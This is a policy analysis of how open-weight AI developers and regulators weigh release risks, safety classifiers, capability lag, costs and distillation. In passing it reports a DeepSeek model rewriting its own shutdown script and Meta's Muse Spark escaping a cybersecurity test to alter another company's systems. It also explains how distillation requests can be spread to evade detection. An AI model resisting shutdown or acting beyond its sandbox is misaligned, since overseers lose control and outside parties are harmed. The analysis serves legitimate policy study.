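| Chemistry and biology | 48 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 50 | 58 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

DeepSeek can first assess the model as a hosted service, where it can put a classifier in front of the model, watch for attacks and close the accounts that attempt them. If tests with these safeguards running show an acceptable risk, the company can offer the model through its app and API.

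The evaluators test the downloadable version again with the filters switched off. The biology result allows release under the usual procedure, but it can't offset the cyber result, so DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis for cyberattacks.

The red line might be that a criminal with no hacking experience could use the model to shut down a hospital's network. In this example, the model without safeguards can take over a small, badly defended network but fails against one with ordinary defences. The committee has no number to settle whether that margin is sufficient. It depends on how many hospitals have ordinary defences and whether a criminal could fine-tune the model until it succeeded.

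If the committee finds no safe margin, DeepSeek can keep the model on its own servers. It can also remove security material from the later stages of training and test the new version. If this lowered the cyber score by 9.5 percentage points, the reduction Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the score would be about 72 and the model would be L2. DeepSeek could then publish it if the red-line analysis was satisfactory, the safeguards were in place and the committee agreed.

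DeepSeek could also wait. If a closed laboratory releases a model that scores 90, the original model drops from L3 to L2 without any change to its weights. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model that scores 84, the original model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis. It is still as useful to an attacker as before, but its release would add less to what attackers can already get.

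### How Moonshot and Z.ai decide

Moonshot stated a narrower aim for K3.1 Pro, which was to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability through open weights. The company defended the release by comparing the model with closed models that were already available to the public.

That comparison is weaker than DeepSeek's threshold for L2. Closed laboratories screen requests, so comparing new weights only with closed models can underestimate what a release adds to attackers' capabilities. The strongest open-weight model is a better baseline because attackers can already use it without a filter.

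Moonshot's test results illustrate how DeepSeek's levels would work. The released version of K3.1 Pro scored just below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the unfiltered build scored just above it. If V4.1-Flash was the strongest open-weight model at the time, filtering moved K3.1 Pro from at least L2 to L1. But each gap may be a single task, and a level that determines whether anyone carries out a red-line analysis shouldn't depend on one task.

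Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks instead of using a capability limit. The delay was part of what Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* calls a "staged model release". DeepSeek's instruction to consider releasing L2 models in stages follows the same idea.

Delaying a release is useful if the developer still has time to act on what it finds. Two weeks may be enough to improve refusal training or repair a filter on the hosted service, but it is hardly enough to remove material from the pretraining data and retrain a large model. Improved refusals also help less once the weights are released. Delay is more likely to reduce harm if defenders can use the model to fix widely used software before attackers get it.

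Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Under DeepSeek's rules, it would probably have been L1 or L2 in that area, so Z.ai could have published it without showing an L3 safety margin. Guancha reports that two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, have announced measures to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models before releasing the weights.

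### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

All three companies' approaches involve marginal risk, which is the danger that a release adds to what is already available:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose attackers using existing tools would carry out 100 successful attacks next year, or 103 if a company released its new model. The marginal risk of the release is three attacks. The company shouldn't count the other 100 against the release, because withholding the model wouldn't prevent them.

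One objection to judging a release only by the risk it adds is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model increases the number of successful attacks by 10%, 100 attacks become 161 after five releases and 259 after ten. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, and none has to justify the whole increase.

Defenders of the marginal risk approach can reply that a single developer still has to decide whether to publish. If an equally capable model is already free to download, keeping another one private inconveniences researchers and businesses but protects almost nobody. Even if the earlier release was a mistake, the later developer can't reverse it.

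This reply works well for a model that only matches what is already available, but less well for one that goes slightly further and so raises the baseline. It also depends on other developers' decisions being fixed. Suppose three companies would each hold back a model if the other two did. Each can use the releases it expects from the others to excuse its own, and all three models come out.

A fixed limit would help. In the example above, a red line at 150 attacks would allow the first four releases, which bring the total to 146, and stop the fifth. DeepSeek's policy has something like this. An L1 model doesn't raise the highest level of danger among open-weight models in its area, while models that do raise it are L2 or L3 and need a red-line analysis. DeepSeek also records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of its releases. This answers the objection well, provided the red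 lines don't move. Without numerical limits, a committee could recreate the problem by accepting a slightly smaller margin each time.

The L1 level has two further gaps. If another company has already published a model beyond the red line, DeepSeek can release a slightly less capable one under the usual procedure. Benchmark scores also don't measure the cost of running a model. A model that hacks almost as well as Kimi K3 but runs on one desktop computer would be L1, even though many more people could use it. V4 Pro sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script, but it too would probably have been L1 in every area, because Concordia AI found its dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight models.

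DeepSeek is clearer about classifiers. It counts a filter on its servers as mitigation for the hosted service, but assumes that the released weights will run without one. Under these rules, a guard model published with the weights might help responsible users, but it shouldn't lower the model's level or enlarge its safety margin.

### China: tiers under discussion and a draft on exports

China has no law that determines which open-weight models a company may publish based on how dangerous they are. Its existing content-filtering rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes growing support for a tiered system, in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

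The legal scholar Chen Bing proposed a three-tier system for open-sourcing technology in May 2026, at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed, or be open only within a strictly controlled group.

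Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second criterion is broad because most capable programming models can find some vulnerabilities. The government would have to specify how serious the vulnerabilities must be, or the list would include many ordinary coding tools.

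The Chinese government has reasons to move slowly. Cheung and Wang explain that open weights let the country's ministries, banks and armed forces run models offline, without depending on a foreign company that could cut them off. A senior engineer at Z.ai told them that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run them at a dangerous scale. That is a fair point about Kimi K3, but it weakens as smaller models improve.

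Official guidance has meanwhile become more detailed. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it covers weapons misuse and the spread of open-source models, and includes a scheme for grading risks. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That July, according to Cheung and Wang, the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

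On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simplified licensing process. In the headline of its briefing, Concordia AI describes the proposal as "not the end of open weight".

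Under the exemption, the controls should not cover later copies of weights that are already on a public site. A ministry that wanted to keep a model in China would therefore have to act before the weights were first uploaded. Even a simplified licence could give officials a chance to do that, depending on how they use it.

A removable classifier would probably have little effect on whether weights could be released under any of these Chinese proposals. Huang's list depends on what people could do with the weights, and a filter they can leave out doesn't change that. The reported export rules depend on the technology and how it leaves the country. Chen's security assessment might consider safeguards, but the proposal doesn't specify whether an assessor would test the model with them on or off.

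### The United States: a voluntary review

The US government has begun a voluntary programme to review advanced models for safety, but had published little about it by August 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies to prevent restrictions on Chinese models.

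The exclusion could produce strange results. In August Meta disclosed that a configuration mistake had let its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get out of a cybersecurity test and alter another company's systems. Meta also planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is no reason to test that version less thoroughly.

A common counterargument is that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also weaken the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning the models or distilling their abilities into another model. This reply isn't very strong, because a closed laboratory can refuse a fine-tuning job or block an account that appears to be distilling its model. A better answer is for reviewers to test the weights without external guardrails, as DeepSeek did,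 and after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Removable safeguards then can't make the model look safer than it is.

A review also needs a consequence for models that fail. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, open or closed and from any country, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. It notes that the government's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 shows such tests are feasible. China already requires foreign companies to pass its content checks before offering models to the public.

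Critics say that banning a model after its weights are online would stop law-abiding companies from using it while criminals kept their copies. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or use them through large cloud companies, and that an American ban could reach both. Such a ban would hinder use of the largest models much more than use of small ones that fit on one graphics chip.

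The government has few laws it can use in the meantime. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted weights that were already public. The administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found no replacement as of August 2026.

If the voluntary review does leave out open weights, it gives developers no reason either to add a removable classifier or to do without one. Under the market-access proposal, whether a removable classifier counts would depend on the tests. A company selling access to a hosted model could reasonably pass with a classifier running, but a company publishing weights should have to pass without it.

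### The European Union: duties that cover open weights

Of these three sets of rules, only the EU's AI Act already places legal safety duties on the developers of powerful open-weight models. It applies to any company, including Chinese companies, that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. New models have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later.

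The Act exempts developers from supplying some technical documents if they publish the weights, the model's architecture and instructions for its use under a free and open licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

This relief ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. Developers usually estimate the total as

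training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, and developers commonly train large models on at least that many. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model (including with adversarial attacks), and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Once the developer publishes the weights, it no longer needs to protect those files from theft, but its other duties remain. Some become harder to fulfil. For example, a developer that can't see how people use its model may never learn of an incident it should report.

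The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. For a hosted service, the company can comply within hours. It can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it has a strong reason to do the risk assessment before publication.

The Act doesn't mention safety classifiers or specify how much they count. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, accepts filters on requests and answers as one possible safeguard. Under the code, safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, including attempts to undo them by fine-tuning, and must suit the way the company distributes the model. A classifier on DeepSeek's servers could therefore count as a safeguard for its European service. But an optional classifier supplied with the downloadable weights would be weak evidence of compliance, because the people most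 likely to cause a serious incident could run the weights without it.

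## Effects on competition with closed laboratories

Existing law leaves many decisions about safeguards to developers, and developers can lose customers when they add safeguards. How many they lose depends on the quality and price of the alternatives.

### How far open-weight models trail

The capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka measures it by finding the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Estimates from different dates can therefore differ even when the method is the same.

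In Raschka's figures for earlier releases, the lag does not decline steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

Other groups estimate longer lags. Mozilla estimates that Chinese models are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

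| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | General ability | Chinese models | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | About 8 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
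| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2 was further behind in AISI's simulated attacks than on its short tasks. The short tasks each test a particular skill, such as working out what a compiled program does, while the simulated attacks require the model to carry out a plan over dozens of steps. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and because a model that gets stuck may be bad at long plans rather than at hacking.

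Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to popular tests in a way that hurt its other abilities (Clark, in *Import AI 465*). Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the longer lag in AISI's simulations is consistent with a milder version of his suspicion, that open-weight models do better on short tests than on long, unfamiliar work.

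All these figures compare public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That matters a great deal for security, but customers can only choose between models they can use. They also consider models other than the leader. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability when it became available through Moonshot's API in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, but Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

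Forecasts of the lag vary widely. In July, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

Both could be right at different times. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a closed laboratory found a better way to train models and jumped ahead. Others then worked out the method and copied it. Open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. If the pattern continues, the lag will grow after the next new method and then shrink again.

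### What customers pay

Open-weight models have a reputation for being cheap, and some of them are. Companies usually advertise a price per token, but a customer cares about the cost of a finished task:

cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / share of attempts that succeed.

This assumes that the customer can recognise a failure and try again with the same chance of success. Input and output tokens have different prices, so a full calculation would work out the cost of each separately.

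The cost of using a model depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token. According to Willison, Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But the average task in Artificial Analysis's index cost $2.11 with K3.1 Pro and $0.72 with GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Maier. K3.1 Pro cost almost three times as much because it used far more tokens. It generated 150 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

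| Cost per task | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 $0.94, GLM-5.2 $0.32, DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04 | Opus 4.8 $1.80, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 |
| General index, autumn 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro $2.11 | GPT-6.1 Sol $0.72 |
| Cyber tasks that both models always solved | GLM-5.2 $6.12 | Opus 4.6 $15.17 |
| Cyber tasks that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28 | Opus 4.5 $12.50 |

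The July figures are from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the cyber figures are from AISI. The tests in the index change between versions, so the July and autumn rows aren't comparable. Within each row, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are much cheaper than their closed rivals, Kimi K3 costs about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3.1 Pro is expensive. A customer who needs the most capable open-weight model may therefore save nothing by avoiding closed models, at least on Moonshot's own service.

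Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Kimi K3 also took about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5 on a set of office tasks.

### Many users, little revenue

Open-weight models already handle a great deal of work. They lead on OpenRouter, and Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks AI alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. This comparison favours Fireworks, because its figure is several months newer and OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT. Token counts also exaggerate the share of wordy models. If K3.1 Pro uses three times as many tokens as a rival for the same task, it appears to do three times as much work.

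Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that many companies use them and that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. These models assist in about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Customer assistance, coding and inventory are among the uses the committees found, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

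Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Open-weight developers can therefore have many users but little income. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and had doubled every year since 2022. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion by August 2026. Even if Z.ai's revenue doubled again in 2026, it would be about 1/300 of Anthropic's.

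When a safety classifier annoys someone, a closed laboratory loses a paying customer, while an open-weight developer may lose only a user who paid it nothing. The open-weight developer also has much less money to spend on testing and classifiers, though.

### Do classifiers drive customers away?

False alarms from safety classifiers give security researchers and biologists a reason to stop using closed laboratories' models, and data retention gives companies that need privacy a reason to do the same. A self-hosted model avoids both problems.

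If a security company sends a request to Fable 5.2 and a classifier passes it to Opus 4.8, the company is choosing between Opus 4.8 and the best open-weight model for that request. The closed laboratory's lead may then be small or gone. On general tests, K3.1 Pro scores above the original Fable 5, which Anthropic presented as more capable than Opus 4.8.

An invented example shows how a classifier can affect the cost of a finished task. A closed model costs $1.50 per attempt and finishes 90% of tasks, so each finished task costs $1.67. An open-weight model costs $1.20 per attempt and finishes 70%, or $1.71 per finished task. Most customers would slightly prefer the closed model. Now suppose the closed model's classifier sends 30% of a security company's tasks to a weaker model that finishes only half of them, at the same price per attempt. The share of finished tasks falls to 78%, and the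 cost of each rises to $1.92. The open-weight model, still $1.71 per finished task, is now cheaper for this customer.

The evidence that customers leave closed laboratories because of their safety classifiers is anecdotal, and there seem to be no published figures. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to analyse an attack on its systems, but only for one urgent job. The programmers who complained on Reddit about Fable 5 often got answers from Opus 4.8 instead, so they were still using Anthropic's service.

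The House committees' findings suggest that American companies adopt Chinese models for other reasons, namely cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. Airbnb reportedly chose Qwen over American models to save money and get faster answers, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. But neither company's main business is the kind that triggers a biology or exploit classifier, so the investigation would probably have missed customers who switched because of these classifiers.

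Usage records could provide better evidence. Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifier in July 2026 and relaxed its biology classifier in August. If false alarms cause users to switch to open-weight models, security companies should have used those models more after July, and biologists less after August. The release of Kimi K3's weights in late July could also have changed usage, but comparing the two groups would remove some of that effect.

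Switching models can also be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. A company that has built its software around Claude may face a similar delay, so a few weeks of false alarms might not make it leave. The same delay would keep a customer that had left from coming back quickly after a classifier improves.

### Four choices for an open-weight developer

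An open-weight developer can put a classifier on its own hosted service. This benefits parents, schools and companies that want a filtered service, as well as people whom the service's users might otherwise harm. The developer pays for the computation and loses some customers to false alarms. Another host may offer those customers the same weights at the same price without a filter.

Rival hosts gain most from this choice. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, so Moonshot may still earn something when a customer moves to one of them. DeepSeek's MIT licence gives it no such income.

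The developer can instead publish an optional classifier with the weights. Hardly anyone loses, because users who dislike it can leave it out. Small companies gain the most, since they get a tested classifier that they couldn't afford to build. The developer pays to train it, but competitors can benefit too. For example, anyone can run Alibaba's Qwen3Guard alongside a DeepSeek model, so Alibaba's work also makes a competitor's model easier to sell. Developers therefore have a reason to share the cost, but each may also prefer to wait for somebody else to pay.

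Filtering the training data affects every user, including those with a good reason to want the missing ability. A security company may choose an unfiltered rival. How much business the developer loses depends on whether the filter also damages abilities that ordinary customers want. Moonshot AI removed security data when it trained K3.1 Pro, and the damage seems to have been small. The company reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include the unfiltered build, but customers who want a programming model would have little reason to reject this one. Removing biology data might drive away even fewer customers, because few companies buy a general model for virology.

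Finally, the developer can withhold the weights of its best model. It then operates as a closed laboratory for that model, with full control over classifiers and accounts, and can charge everyone who uses the model. Other hosts, self-hosters and researchers cannot get the weights.

A Chinese developer would have trouble turning those users into paying customers. Airbnb can use Qwen because the model runs on American servers without sending guests' data to Alibaba. If Alibaba offered its next model only through its own service, Airbnb would probably keep using the older weights or choose another open-weight model. Alibaba would lose influence and goodwill but very little revenue, because Airbnb pays it nothing now.

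A short delay in publishing a model's weights is a milder form of withholding them. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. During that time, Moonshot had no competition from other hosts and could still change the model.

### When restraint holds

Whether a developer can afford a safeguard depends partly on what its rivals do. Suppose two open-weight developers, A and B, each decide whether to filter hacking knowledge out of their models. Each earns $80 million a year from ordinary customers, who don't care about the filter. Customers who want the hacking knowledge spend $20 million in total and buy only unfiltered models. Regulated customers, such as banks, buy only filtered ones. If both developers offer what one of these last two groups wants, they split that group's spending equally. If neither does, the group buys from a closed laboratory.

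The table gives each developer's annual income in millions of dollars, with A's first. All the numbers are invented.

| | Regulated customers worth $6 million | Worth $16 million | Worth $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filter | 83, 83 | 88, 88 | 105, 105 |
| A filters, B doesn't | 86, 100 | 96, 100 | 130, 100 |
| Neither filters | 90, 90 | 90, 90 | 90, 90 |

When regulated customers are worth $6 million, A earns $86 million if it alone filters and $90 million if it goes without a filter like B, so it drops the filter. When those customers are worth $50 million, B earns more by filtering too, so both companies filter.

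In the middle column, A keeps its filter because it does better with it ($96 million rather than $90 million), while B stays unfiltered because it does better without one ($100 million rather than $88 million). An attacker can still download B's model, so a safeguard can be profitable for a developer without reducing the danger to anyone outside its own customers.

In this example, a developer profits from being the only one to filter if regulated customers are worth more than half as much as the customers who want the removed ability. Both developers filter only if regulated customers are worth more than twice as much. A law that fined B for publishing an unfiltered model could lead both to filter with far fewer regulated customers, as could a rule that government agencies buy only filtered models.

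The example also assumes that the two models are equally good. If A's model is far ahead, A's restraint works until B catches up, because B has nothing comparable to publish. The length of that period depends on the lag between open-weight developers. Raschka puts the leading Chinese and American developers about three months apart, but several Chinese developers are closer to each other. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek already had an open-weight model that scored slightly higher on Moonshot's own hacking test, so Moonshot's filter couldn't keep that level of ability from attackers, though it may have avoided making matters worse.

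Withholding weights has the same weakness, so DeepSeek's risk levels relax the requirements for a model once competitors have published stronger models.

### Classifiers against distillation

Distillation lets a developer that is behind train on a leading model's answers instead of discovering for itself how to produce them.

American officials say that Chinese developers have done this on a large scale. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

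The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Because Anthropic suspended the model for much of June, the public could use it for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. That is long enough to collect answers for a late stage of training, but probably much too short for those answers to account for most of what a model of K3's size can do. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, which were available for longer.

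Detecting distillation is hard because the requests can look ordinary. A developer that wants training data on programming may ask the model to fix programs. Suppose it wants a million answers and spreads the requests over 1,000 accounts for 30 days. Each account then sends about 33 requests a day, as many as a busy programmer might send. A classifier designed to detect attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning could miss these requests, because the developer asks only for final answers.

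The laboratory therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of requests built from the same template. This requires keeping records, which is one of the things that puts off customers who want privacy. Stricter detection would also flag some harmless customers, such as a company that sends thousands of similar requests to test its own software.

If detection worked well, open-weight developers would have to do more of their own research and training, and the lag would probably grow. Nobody has measured by how much. Ahmed's nine-month figure reflects the combined effects of a crackdown on distillation, American export controls and the limits of Chinese chips, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of classifiers alone. Cloutier and colleagues expect leading laboratories' methods to get out eventually, partly through distillation. They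 describe open-weight models catching up twice as fast in each new era, and an end to that pattern would be one sign that blocking distillation had worked.

Open weights also limit what such a classifier can do. If one developer distills a closed model and publishes the weights, every other developer can run the published model on its own hardware and train on its outputs, and closed laboratories cannot monitor this. The classifier has no effect on these later copies, so it has to stop the first one.

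Ordinary safety classifiers may interfere with distillation by accident. The Decoder suggests that this explains Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so training data collected from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. A model trained on it would do well on general tests and badly on hacking. K3's scores fit this explanation. It was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but it scored 32% on exploit development in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, where the leading American models averaged 76%.

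GLM-5.2's results fit this explanation less well. CAISI put its overall ability about six months behind, while AISI found it only four months behind on short cyber tasks, so it showed no special weakness in hacking. K3.1 Pro also complicates the explanation, because its hacking ability rose sharply even though Moonshot had removed the security data. These results suggest that closed laboratories' classifiers at most delay the spread of hacking ability through distillation.

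### How far to trust rivals' warnings

Anthropic has warned since April 2026 that others would soon match the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview. In the announcement, quoted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), the company wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that the consequences could be severe. In July, Clark wrote that releasing models like Kimi K3 would spread powerful AI beyond anyone's control, but also expected great benefits for entrepreneurs and anyone able to run the model.

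Anthropic and OpenAI both have a financial interest in such warnings. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that good, cheap open-weight models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. A rule that kept the best open-weight models off the market would remove that threat. OpenAI's interest is more mixed because it also publishes open-weight models, though most of its best models are closed.

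An interested party can still be right, so it helps to check each claim against evidence from people who don't sell closed models. Anthropic's prediction about timing has held up well. By September, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, an American laboratory that the House committees don't name was reporting that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well. That laboratory is also a competitor, but *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Barry's estimate of the model's lag, also from Epoch AI, is close to the laboratory's account. AISI, a government body, agrees that publishing the weights of a model with strong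 hacking skills creates a lasting risk.

The prediction of severe harm is less certain. Lambert, who works on open models and so has an interest on the other side, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little visible effect. Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, there would have been more attacks but nothing like a catastrophe. A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. At the end of that month, Lambert largely kept to the original view but admitted being nervous about it and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

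The House committees cite public reports of at least one case of serious harm, in which an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source program for AI-driven penetration testing, powered by a DeepSeek model. A better classifier on DeepSeek's hosted service might have helped if the attacker used that service, but not if the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the model.

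Strong evidence supports the warnings that dangerous abilities spread quickly and that a removable safeguard does little to stop a determined attacker. The evidence for their claims about how much damage will follow is weaker. A laboratory's commercial interest matters most when it moves from describing the danger to recommending a rule, because the same evidence could support both a ban on open weights and a programme to repair software faster, and only the ban would remove a competitor.

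### Safeguards as a selling point

Safeguards might also help open-weight models compete. A bank or hospital that wants to use AI usually has to show an auditor its controls. If it uses a closed model, it depends on classifiers that the laboratory designed for all its customers and can change at any time. An open-weight model with a good guard model lets it write its own rules, test them on its own data, keep the records and leave the system unchanged until the next audit.

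Sharing the work would make this more attractive. If several developers jointly built and tested a set of classifiers, each would pay a fraction of the cost, and a bank could change models without replacing its controls. In the invented example above, this would make regulated customers worth more to developers that filter or screen, and the value of those customers is the reason developers keep doing so.

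There is little evidence yet that customers would pay for safety classifiers in open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash adopted Chinese models without waiting for shared safeguards, and the House committees don't list safety among the reasons for adoption. Banks and hospitals may behave differently, but finding out would require surveying them or tracking what they buy.

A classifier that blocks questions about toxins also doesn't address the House committees' worries about the political priorities of Chinese developers and American companies becoming dependent on them. An American bank with the same worries might run the shared classifier with Amazon's Ergo, even though Ergo is about three months behind K3.1 Pro. American open-weight developers could therefore gain more from shared safeguards than the Chinese companies that helped build them.
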